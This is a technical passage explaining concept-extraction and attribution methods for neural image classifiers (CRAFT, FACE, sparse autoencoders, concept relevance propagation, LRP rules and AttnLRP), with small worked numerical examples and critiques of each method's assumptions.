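CRAFT can split a concept into sub-concepts using an earlier layer. It selects the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept, computes their activations in that layer, and runs NMF again on these activations alone to get a vector for each sub-concept. Repeating the procedure produces a tree of concepts for the class.

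This makes the choice of starting layer less critical, since a user can correct it afterwards, but somebody still has to decide when a concept is too mixed to understand. The fixed 10% is also arbitrary. If only 2% of crops show a concept clearly, most of the selected crops will show something else.

### Sobol indices: how much a concept matters

NMF finds concepts that reconstruct activations well. Grass may be needed to reconstruct the activation of a zebra photograph even if it has no effect on the zebra logit, so CRAFT needs a separate measure of importance. Fel and colleagues rejected the TCAV score because it relies on gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, especially far from the output.

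CRAFT measures each concept's importance with a total Sobol index, a standard measure of how much an input affects a system's output. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a separate random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation from the reduced coefficients, and passes it through the rest of the network. It repeats this many times with new random numbers. The more strongly the output depends on the concepts, the more it varies across repetitions. A concept's index is the share of this variance that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others.

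Let $M_1, \dots, M_r$ be the random numbers, called masks, and $Y$ the output. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all masks except $M_i$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when those masks are fixed.

In the example with stripes and grass, suppose the zebra logit is $a_1 + a_2 + 0.5a_3$, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the three entries of the activation. One unit of stripes, $(1, 0, 1)$, adds 1.5 to the logit, and one unit of grass adds 1. The image contains two units of stripes and one of grass, so its logit is $3 + 1 = 4$. With masks, the output is

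$$Y = 3M_1 + M_2$$

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by 3 multiplies the variance by 9. The variance of $Y$ is therefore $9/12 + 1/12 = 10/12$. Fixing $M_2$ leaves a variance of 9/12, so the index for stripes is 0.9. Fixing $M_1$ leaves 1/12, so the index for grass is 0.1.

Stripes contribute 3 of the logit's 4 points, or 75%, but their index is 0.9. Variance depends on the square of each contribution, so the strongest concept's index is larger than its share of the logit. Squaring also removes the sign. If grass lowered the logit by 1 instead of raising it, the output would be $3M_1 - M_2$ and the indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1. A user who wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers the logit has to check this separately.

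The two indices add up to 1 because the two concepts act independently. If the later layers responded only to stripes and grass together, so that $Y = M_1M_2$, each index would be $4/7$, or about 0.57. They would add up to more than 1 because the variance that depends on the combination counts towards both concepts. TCAV has no counterpart to this shared variance, since it moves the activation along one direction at a time.

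TCAV can't separate the two concepts in the original example either. Stripes and grass both have a TCAV score of 1 because adding more of each always raises the logit. In deletion tests by Fel and colleagues, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

### From a concept back to pixels

CRAFT can also show where a concept appears in an image. To do this, it computes how the concept's coefficient $u_i$ changes when a pixel changes. This calculation combines how the activation changes with the pixels and how the coefficient changes with the activation. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, gives the first part. The second part is harder because CRAFT finds the coefficient by searching for the best non-negative combination of concept vectors, rather than by using a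 simple formula.

Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the end of the search, the coefficients $u$ and the activation $a$ satisfy certain equations that hold only at the best solution, written together as $F(u, a) = 0$. If the activation changes slightly, the coefficients have to change in such a way that the equations still hold. This determines the derivative without retracing the steps of the search:

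$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

In the example, the condition for the stripes coefficient $u_1$ is $a_1 + a_3 - 2u_1 = 0$, which gives $u_1 = 2$ for the activation $(2, 1, 2)$. If $a_1$ rises by 0.1, $u_1$ has to rise by 0.05 to keep the left side at zero. A rise in $a_3$ has the same effect, while $a_2$ has none. The derivative of the stripes coefficient with respect to the activation is therefore $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, and backpropagation carries it from the layer to the pixels.

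In this example, one could also solve the condition for $u_1$ directly. With 25 overlapping concept vectors, implicit differentiation accounts for the requirement that coefficients be nonnegative, while the obvious shortcut, a matrix formula called the pseudo-inverse, ignores it. When this requirement keeps a coefficient at zero, a small change in the activation usually leaves it there, so the derivative is zero.

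With this derivative, CRAFT can use almost any saliency method to draw a heatmap for each concept. Fel and colleagues use GradCAM for some of theirs. The heatmaps have the same weaknesses as the saliency method used to make them. They show which pixels raise the concept's coefficient, but not whether that coefficient matters for the class.

In one example from the CRAFT paper, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary saliency map showed which parts of the image influenced the classification, but not why. CRAFT returned two main concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", and located "ski pants" on the astronaut's legs. Their explanation is that people in pictures of snow shovels often wear ski pants. This is plausible, and a user would be unlikely to think of it from the saliency map alone. But "ski pants" is the researchers'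 name for a group of image crops, and the network may have responded to any thick, pale fabric.

### Four methods for one problem

K-means and NMF both describe activations as combinations of a limited set of vectors. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the common extraction methods all minimise $\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2$ and differ only in their constraints on $U$ and $W$. Statisticians call this problem dictionary learning, and the concept bank is the dictionary.

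| Method | Constraint | What an image can contain | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Exactly one concept | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The concept vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other | Any amount of every concept, including negative amounts | Some variants of ICE |
| NMF | $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries | Non-negative amounts of several concepts | CRAFT, ICE |
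| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes $U$ from $A$, with at most $K$ non-zero entries per row | Up to $K$ concepts from a bank that may be very large | Newer work |

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) is a method from 2021 that factorises the activations without averaging over positions first.

The constraints affect the reconstruction even in the small example. With $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ as cluster centres, k-means would assign the activation $(2, 1, 2)$ to stripes, the nearer centre, and replace it with $(1, 0, 1)$. This removes the grass and halves the amount of stripes, so the logit falls from 4 to 1.5. A sparse autoencoder with the same two vectors and $K = 1$ could keep the full amount of stripes and reconstruct $(2, 0, 2)$, with a logit of 3. NMF reproduces the activation exactly.

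PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a concept that is equally present in every image. If every photograph of a dog shows the head, the head adds no variation, and Fel and colleagues warn that PCA may overlook it. PCA's reconstructions can also contain negative activations in a layer where ReLU makes them impossible.

They compared k-means, PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes in the last layer before the logits of three networks. These are the results for ResNet-50:

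| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability across subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between the distributions of original and reconstructed activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

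The paper describes sparsity as the share of nonzero coefficients, but the value of 0.95 for k-means only makes sense as the share of coefficients that are zero.

Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best compromise. It is nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable, and unlike k-means it can represent mixtures. But it isn't the sole best method on any of the five measures, so the recommendation depends on how much weight each property gets. None of the measures shows whether the network uses the concepts.

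The reconstruction errors are large for all three methods. If relative error has its usual meaning, the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, a value of 0.57 means that the part the concept bank leaves out is more than half as long as the activation. CRAFT measures importance on the reconstruction, so its results are informative about the network only if the missing part has little effect on the prediction.

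### Which measure of importance is best

To rank concepts within the same framework, Fel and colleagues apply saliency methods to the concepts' coefficients instead of to pixels. The derivative behind the TCAV score then corresponds to the plain gradient. They also adapt seven other methods, including occlusion, which sets one coefficient to zero and measures the drop in the logit, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks that leave the concept intact.

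Fel and colleagues' main result concerns the last layer before the logits, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Each concept therefore contributes separately to the logit, by its coefficient times the effect of one unit of that concept. They prove that occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all rank concepts by this contribution. Removing concepts in that order lowers the logit as fast as possible, so these four methods get the best possible scores in deletion tests. They also get the best possible scores in tests that add concepts one by one.

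The plain gradient isn't among them, because it ignores how much of a concept an image contains. Take a second image with the activation $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$, which means half a unit of stripes and one unit of grass:

| Measure | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the coefficient | 1.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.75 | 1 |
| RISE | 1.25 | 1.375 |
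| Sobol index | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Removing the grass lowers this image's logit by 1 and removing the stripes lowers it by only 0.75, but the gradient ranks stripes first. In this layer, it would do so for every image. The Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, ranks the two correctly here, but neither it nor the gradient is on the list of optimal methods. If two concepts contributed 1 and −2, the Sobol index would rank the second one first, even though removing it raises the logit.

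The proof doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the logit is no longer a weighted sum. It also takes the concept bank as given, so a ranking can be optimal even when the concepts are badly chosen.

In tests on a ResNet-50, both the extraction and the ranking of concepts scored better towards the end of the network, so Fel and colleagues recommend the last layer before the logits. CRAFT uses recursion because late layers blend concepts together, but a blended concept can still score well in these tests, which reward accurate reconstruction and fast changes in the output.

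Because these methods score each image, they can also show how often the network relies on a concept. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network was right on only 40% of the images where a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important concept. An orange that it mistook for a lemon also scored highest for peel texture. Grouping images by their most important concept is a practical way to sort a model's mistakes, though a low success rate may only mean that images with piles of fruit are harder for other reasons.

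### Sparse autoencoders and transformers

NMF requires non-negative activations. Fel and colleagues state this assumption in the CRAFT paper and note that any network satisfies it after a ReLU. Vision transformers and some recent convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, usually have both positive and negative activations, so CRAFT's factorisation can't be applied to them as it stands.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, therefore used two relatives of NMF on ConvNeXt and three kinds of vision transformer. Semi-NMF still requires non-negative coefficients but lets concept vectors have entries of either sign. Convex-NMF builds each concept vector as a weighted average of real activations. Both work on any layer, but concepts can now partly cancel each other. With the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, one unit of each gives $(1, 2)$, so the second concept cancels most of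 what the first concept adds to channel one. Removing a concept is also harder to interpret when activations can have either sign, because zero no longer means that a filter detected nothing, as it does after a ReLU.

The main alternative for such models is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to reproduce the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of coefficients,

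$$z = \sigma(aW_{\text{enc}} + b)$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a concept vector and adds up the results, just as CRAFT does. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most coefficients at zero. The original version adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and the TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero.

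Sparse autoencoders also use non-negative coefficients, but the activations can have any sign. They are trained in batches with the same methods as other neural networks, so they can handle far more data than NMF. On all four models, they reconstructed activations more accurately than Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF at the same sparsity, but were much less consistent between training runs. When Fel and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the same transformer's activations with different random seeds, the best-matching concept vectors from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their archetypal autoencoder requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, which raised consistency to the level of the older methods.

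### Building predictions into the factorisation

All of these methods choose concepts that reconstruct activations well, but none checks whether the network makes the same prediction from the reconstruction. A small error in the activation can change the prediction a lot. Suppose the logit is $a_1 + 10a_2$ and the activation is $(5, 0.3)$, which gives a logit of 8. The reconstructions $(4.7, 0.3)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have a squared error of 0.09, so NMF's objective scores them equally, but the first gives a logit of 7.7 and the second gives 5.

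*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters in practice. It took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced their activations with reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network again. With CRAFT's reconstructions, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. For the other 60% of these images, CRAFT's concepts describe activations that lead to a different prediction from the one they are supposed to explain. *FACE* singles out this example, so it shouldn't be taken as typical, but CRAFT users can easily run the same check on their own model before trusting the concepts.

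FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) adds the prediction to the quantity that NMF minimises. Let $p$ be the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations and $q$ those it computes from the reconstructions. FACE solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count relative to the reconstruction error. Otherwise FACE works like CRAFT. It ranks concepts by their Sobol indices and needs non-negative activations.

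A small KL divergence guarantees similar predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If the divergence is 0.02, they add up to at most 0.2, so no class's probability can change by more than 0.1. In the test on ResNet-34, FACE's reconstructions kept 100% accuracy in every class. Bhusal and colleagues also report that FACE did better than CRAFT and ICE in deletion and insertion tests on three datasets.

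The change can affect the explanation. For images of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that FACE comes closer to the network's reasoning. FACE's reconstruction preserves the network's predictions, which is a good reason to prefer it, but this doesn't establish that the network represents fur and head separately, or that FACE divides the activation as the network does.

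The example with stripes and grass shows why. If we keep the vector $(1, 0, 1)$ for stripes but replace grass with $(1, 1, 1)$, which might be called "striped animal on grass", the activation $(2, 1, 2)$ becomes one unit of each. The reconstruction is still exact, the logit is still 4, and the divergence is still zero. Reconstruction also stays exact, with zero divergence, for every image that contains at least as much of the old stripes concept as of grass. But the two concepts now contribute 1.5 and 2.5 to the logit, and the Sobol index for stripes drops from 0.9 to 0.26. On such images, FACE's objective gives both concept banks the same perfect value, although a different concept matters most in each.

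## Concept relevance propagation: tracing a prediction through channels

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) treats each of the network's existing channels as a concept and calculates how much of a prediction passes through it, so it doesn't need a concept bank. This avoids the choice of factorisation, which can change the results of CRAFT and FACE, but it only helps if single channels correspond to something a person would call a concept. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so its results also depend on LRP's rules for dividing up a score.

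### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the logit of one class and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and all the contributions to unit $j$ add up to $z_j$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives

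$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

from it. The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all units in the next layer. A ReLU passes relevance back unchanged.

The fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1 for each unit $j$, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, means the values in the heatmap add up to the logit. Many units also add a constant, called a bias, to their inputs. LRP can either treat the bias as an extra input with its own relevance or spread that relevance over the real inputs.

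Consider a network with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, which both have the value 1, and two channels:

$$\text{fur} = 3a + b \qquad \text{eye} = 0.5a + 1.5b$$

The logit for "dog" is the sum of the two channels, $4 + 2 = 6$, so fur gets a relevance of 4 and eye gets 2. Fur passes 3 to pixel $a$ and 1 to pixel $b$, while eye passes 0.5 to $a$ and 1.5 to $b$. Plain LRP adds these up for each pixel, which gives 3.5 for $a$ and 2.5 for $b$.

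A different network could produce the same heatmap. With $\text{fur} = 2a + 2b$ and $\text{eye} = 1.5a + 0.5b$, the channels still have the values 4 and 2, and the pixels still get 3.5 and 2.5. But the eye channel now depends mostly on pixel $a$ instead of pixel $b$.

### Conditional heatmaps

CRP keeps the channels apart by setting the relevance of all but the chosen ones to zero before the backward pass continues. If $\theta$ is the set of chosen channels in a layer, the rule becomes

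$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to a channel in } \theta \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result is a conditional heatmap. Its values add up to the chosen channel's share of the logit:

| Channels kept | Pixel $a$ | Pixel $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Eye | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both (plain LRP) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

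Plain LRP already uses a mask of this kind at the output, where it keeps one class and sets the others to zero. CRP allows masks in any layer and in several layers at once. Choosing two channels in the same layer gives the relevance that passes through either, while choosing channels in different layers gives only the relevance that passes through the masks in all of those layers.

One plain LRP pass gives the total relevance of every channel. A user can rank the channels first and then run one more backward pass for each heatmap they want. The open-source package zennit-crp automates this.

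The totals matter because heatmaps can mislead people about how much each concept contributes. Achtibat and colleagues found that fur contributed more than the eye to the prediction for a photograph of a dog, although the ordinary heatmap emphasised the eye. Fur covers much more of the picture, so its relevance is spread more thinly. For example, if fur has a total relevance of 4 over 400 pixels and the eye has 2 over 20, each eye pixel gets ten times as much relevance as each fur pixel.

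For the Northern Flicker whose ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, the most relevant concept was the dotted texture of the plumage. Other relevant channels seemed to detect red spots and black eyes.

A channel's relevance can differ from the amount by which the logit would fall without it. The two are equal in the example above because the logit is a simple sum. If the network instead computed the logit as $\max(0, \text{fur} + \text{eye} - 3)$, the basic rule would still assign a relevance of 4 to fur, 2 to eye and −3 to the bias. But removing fur would lower the logit by only 3, from 3 to 0.

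### Relevance maximisation

A channel's heatmap and total relevance don't show what the channel detects. Researchers usually find this out with activation maximisation, which collects the images that activate the channel most. CRP's counterpart, relevance maximisation, collects the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a prediction. The software can rank images by the channel's total relevance or by its highest relevance at any one position.

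Whole photographs often have too much in common to show which part a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each image to the region that can affect the channel's most active unit. They then smooth the conditional heatmap and black out the parts of the image where it falls below 40% of its maximum. For one channel, the full pictures had no obvious common feature, but the heatmaps all highlighted something orange or red.

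A channel's activation and relevance can differ because relevance also depends on how later layers use the channel. Suppose three channels all have an activation of 5 on a picture of a laptop, and the "laptop" logit weights them by 0.6, 0 and −0.4. Their contributions are 3, 0 and −2, so the first supports the class, the second has no effect and the third counts against it.

Achtibat and colleagues found something similar in a late layer of a VGG-16. Four channels had similar activations and seemed to detect buttons or keys. The conditional heatmaps for an example picture of each class showed that the network used them differently:

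| Channel | What its images show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keys in a typical keyboard layout | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular buttons | Close to zero | Close to zero or slightly negative |

Channel 446 was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels because they activate similarly would lose the distinction the network makes between a laptop and a remote control.

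Relevance maximisation can also show how a channel's use differs between classes. The most activating images for a group of VGG-16 channels suggested that they detected white strokes. Their most relevant images showed that the network used them to detect written characters, including watermarks. For the class "puma", one of the same channels picked up whiskers. In a user study, participants shown CRP's heatmaps and reference images were better at telling whether a network relied on a black border than those shown ordinary saliency maps.

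Relevance starts from the logit, so images with a high logit have more relevance to distribute and are more likely to be selected. When the user restricts the search to one class, the images will also resemble each other because they show the same kind of object. Similar images are therefore weak evidence that the channel detects only one thing. Images with moderate relevance, or images of other classes, provide a better test.

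### Concept atlases

A concept atlas combines many conditional heatmaps into one picture. The software divides the image into regions of similar pixels, adds up each channel's relevance in each region, and colours the region by the channel with the highest sum. A pattern of dots can show the channel with the second-highest sum. In the fur and eye example, pixel $a$ would get the colour for fur, since 3 is more than 0.5, and pixel $b$ would get the colour for eye, since 1.5 is more than 1.

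In the atlas for the Northern Flicker, the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels dominate the head, and two "dots" channels cover most of the upper body. The red-spot channel is also the second most relevant in the tail, which has a red stripe that the network apparently uses.

An atlas shows only the order of the channels in each region, so a region where the leading channel has a relevance of 0.01 looks the same as one where it has a relevance of 3. A channel that comes third everywhere doesn't appear, even if its total relevance is large. An atlas is therefore best read together with the channel totals.

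### Concept composition graphs

CRP can also break down a channel into channels of earlier layers. It masks everything except the channel of interest and passes its relevance back by one layer:

$$R_i^{l-1}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $j$ is the channel of interest in layer $l$, $i$ is a channel in the previous layer, and the sums run over all positions $(p,q)$ and $(u,v)$ in the two layers. Ranking the earlier channels by this number shows which of them contributed most. Repeating this step produces a concept composition graph, whose lines are thicker where more relevance flows.

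Achtibat and colleagues give an example using a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. They gave the name "animal on branch" to channel 102 in a late layer of a VGG-16 network. For this photograph, channel 102 depended on channels for horizontal wood and knobby brown textures, and on others for colourful feathers and threads.

The graph is specific to the photograph because a contribution is an activation times a weight. The weight between a wood channel and channel 102 is the same for every picture, but a picture without wood gives that connection little or no relevance. A composition graph therefore shows which connections carried relevance in one prediction, not all those that could matter given the weights. This makes it resemble a circuit, but building it does not test whether the selected channels would be enough to produce the prediction. The published graph also keeps only the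 two most relevant contributors to each channel.

### Is a channel a concept?

In describing CRP, Achtibat and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that each channel represents exactly one concept, because all units of a channel share one filter. They also cite many earlier studies that found channels with recognisable meanings.

But they expect that a concept is usually encoded by a set of channels, either because several channels duplicate each other or because the concept corresponds to a combination of them. They also acknowledge that some units respond to unrelated things, and that the name a person gives a unit is often subjective.

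Both problems can affect the ranking. If two channels detect fur and split its relevance of 4 equally, each gets 2, and fur no longer seems to matter more than eye. The user can recover the total of 4 by putting both channels into one CRP mask, but has to know that they belong together. Similar activations don't prove this, as the button channels showed. Conversely, a polysemantic channel's total may combine the relevance of several things in the picture under one name.

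Conservation doesn't help to settle whether a channel is a concept, since the relevance adds up to the logit for any complete way of dividing the activation. In the example, the activation $(4, 2)$ can also be written as

$$(4, 2) = 2 \cdot (1, 1) + 2 \cdot (1, 0)$$

The vector $(1, 1)$ might stand for "furry face" and $(1, 0)$ for "other fur". Their contributions to the logit are 4 and 2, which again add up to 6.

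One good reason to prefer channels over arbitrary directions like these is that a ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the division into channels is part of the network's computation. This makes channels a sensible place to start, but it doesn't imply that each channel has a single meaning.

### The choice of relevance rule

Conservation also leaves open how a unit should divide its relevance. The basic rule often produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks, so LRP's developers have proposed several alternatives and recommend using different ones in different parts of a network. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two active inputs:

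| Rule | What it changes | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Nothing | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| ε-rule, with ε = 0.5 | Adds ε to the size of the denominator | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| γ-rule, with γ = 1 | Multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, with α = 2 and β = 1 | Divides positive and negative contributions separately | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| z⁺-rule | Ignores negative contributions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

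ε is usually much smaller than here, so the ε-rule loses almost no relevance. The other rules conserve the total exactly but give the second input relevances ranging from −2 to 0, even though the network and the image are the same in every row. A statement such as "this channel counts against the class" may therefore depend on the rule as well as the model, so anyone who reports CRP results should name the rules they used.

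*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out that the basic rule is equivalent to a much simpler method, multiplying the gradient by the input, in networks with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the highest value in each small area). This explains the noise, since gradients in deep networks are noisy. In such networks, LRP therefore differs from gradient methods only through its modified rules, which have attracted the most criticism.

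### Do the heatmaps ignore later layers?

Sixt and colleagues show mathematically why some modified rules can produce almost the same heatmap for different classes. Under the z⁺-rule, every unit passes back only positive shares, so the relevance is multiplied by a series of matrices without negative entries. Under fairly general conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. The pattern of the heatmap then no longer depends on where the relevance started.

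The shares from the earlier example show how quickly this can happen. Fur passes 3/4 of its relevance to one unit and 1/4 to the other, and eye does the reverse. Suppose several layers in a row divide relevance in these proportions:

| Layers passed | Start with 6 at the first unit | Start with 6 at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |
| 1 | (4.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 4.5) |
| 3 | (3.38, 2.63) | (2.63, 3.38) |
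| 5 | (3.09, 2.91) | (2.91, 3.09) |

After five layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started.

Sixt and colleagues also showed the effect in real networks. For one photograph in a VGG-16, the z⁺-rule produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The αβ-rule with the common values α = 2 and β = 1 also converged in their tests on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. Larger values avoided this in the VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy. The basic rule does not have this convergence problem.

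The analysis concerns class heatmaps, but the same mathematics applies to CRP's conditional heatmaps. If the layers below two channels mix relevance in this way, the channels' heatmaps will become more alike as relevance moves back toward the pixels. Convolutional layers slow this down because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. The heatmaps of two channels active in different parts of the image should therefore remain distinguishable, but those of two channels active in the same part may not.

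The channel totals are less exposed because they depend only on the layers between the channel and the logit. The z⁺-rule alone also can't account for the button channels, since it never turns a positive logit into negative relevance and some of those channels had negative relevance.

Binder and colleagues replied to the randomisation tests by arguing that heatmaps stay similar because the lower layers are intact. To show this for LRP, they kept the layers of a VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. LRP heatmaps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed blank. Explaining the twelfth layer's activations, which involves no later layers, produced a similar pattern.

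This is a good reply to the randomisation test, but a weaker one to the cat and spaniel example. It explains why both heatmaps leave the background blank, but not why they should be almost identical on the animal when the network can distinguish the two classes.

Recent papers have not resolved the disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the randomisation tests as necessary, though not sufficient, for an attribution method to count as an explanation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why such heatmaps look convincing but barely change under randomisation. It shows that the heatmaps tend to line up with the input image, and that random weights in the later layers do little to disrupt this alignment.

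*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests an LRP variant called SplitLRP on a VGG-16 whose last layers have random weights. By two of the measures, the heatmaps before and after randomisation were almost identical, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. The third, which Binder and colleagues criticise, gave a similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper attributes the insensitivity to the method's non-negative weight matrices, which fits the diagnosis by Sixt and colleagues.

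CRP users can compare heatmaps for several channels and classes on the same image. If the heatmaps all look alike, the propagation rules are probably obscuring the differences.

### Detectors, prototypes and other directions

LRP can start from any score, so CRP isn't limited to classifiers. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies CRP to object detectors and segmentation models. The backward pass starts from the score of a detected object in a detector, and from a segmentation logit in a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel.

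The same paper uses Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which extend CRP from single images to a whole dataset. CRP gives each prediction a list of channel relevances, and PCX summarises the typical patterns in these lists as prototypes. Suppose the fur and eye channels have relevances of 5 and 1 in side views of dogs, and 1 and 5 in close-ups of their faces. Averaging these two patterns would give 3 for both channels, which fits neither group, so PCX can describe the pictures better with a prototype for each group.

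CRP can also use a direction in place of a channel. In the paper on disaster models, a linear classifier finds these directions, as in TCAV. Using directions removes the assumption that each concept has its own channel, but brings back the weaknesses of CAVs. If the direction for "horse" partly represents meadows, some of the relevance assigned to it will belong to meadows.

### Transformers and AttnLRP

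Vision transformers need additional rules. They represent each image patch as a vector called a token. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The layer computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from the tokens. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into attention weights $A$ that add up to 1, and the output $O$ is a weighted sum of the values. Here $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The basic LRP rule assumes a weighted sum with fixed weights, but neither the softmax nor the product of two activations has that form.

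*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token, as the main reasons explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution, later known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. Relevance then flows only through the values, so the explanation leaves out why a token's attention weight is higher for one patch than for another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations also left out the layers between the attention steps.

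Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules that send relevance through the attention weights as well:

- Products: when the layer multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half of the product's relevance.
- LayerNorm: the rule treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. A direct linear approximation would lose about 99% of it to a bias term.
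- Softmax: the rule uses a linear approximation that includes a bias, because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

For softmax inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \left( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \right)$$

With inputs of 1 and 0, a softmax outputs about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 2 and the second has none, the first input gets $1 \cdot (2 - 0.73 \cdot 2) \approx 0.54$ and the second gets 0. The other 1.46 goes to the bias. The AttnLRP paper counts this relevance as preserved, but it never reaches the image, so the pixels' relevances may not add up to the logit.

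The paper tests the rules by deleting parts of the input in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the resulting curves. A larger area is better. These are some of the results for ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
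| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, also with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

Most of the improvement comes from the γ-rule in the ordinary linear layers, which adds 3.53 to CP-LRP's score, while the new attention rules add only 0.13. According to the paper, users still have to tune γ for vision transformers. The attention rules make more difference in the language model LLaMA 2, where the score for predicting words in Wikipedia articles rises from 7.85 to 10.93.

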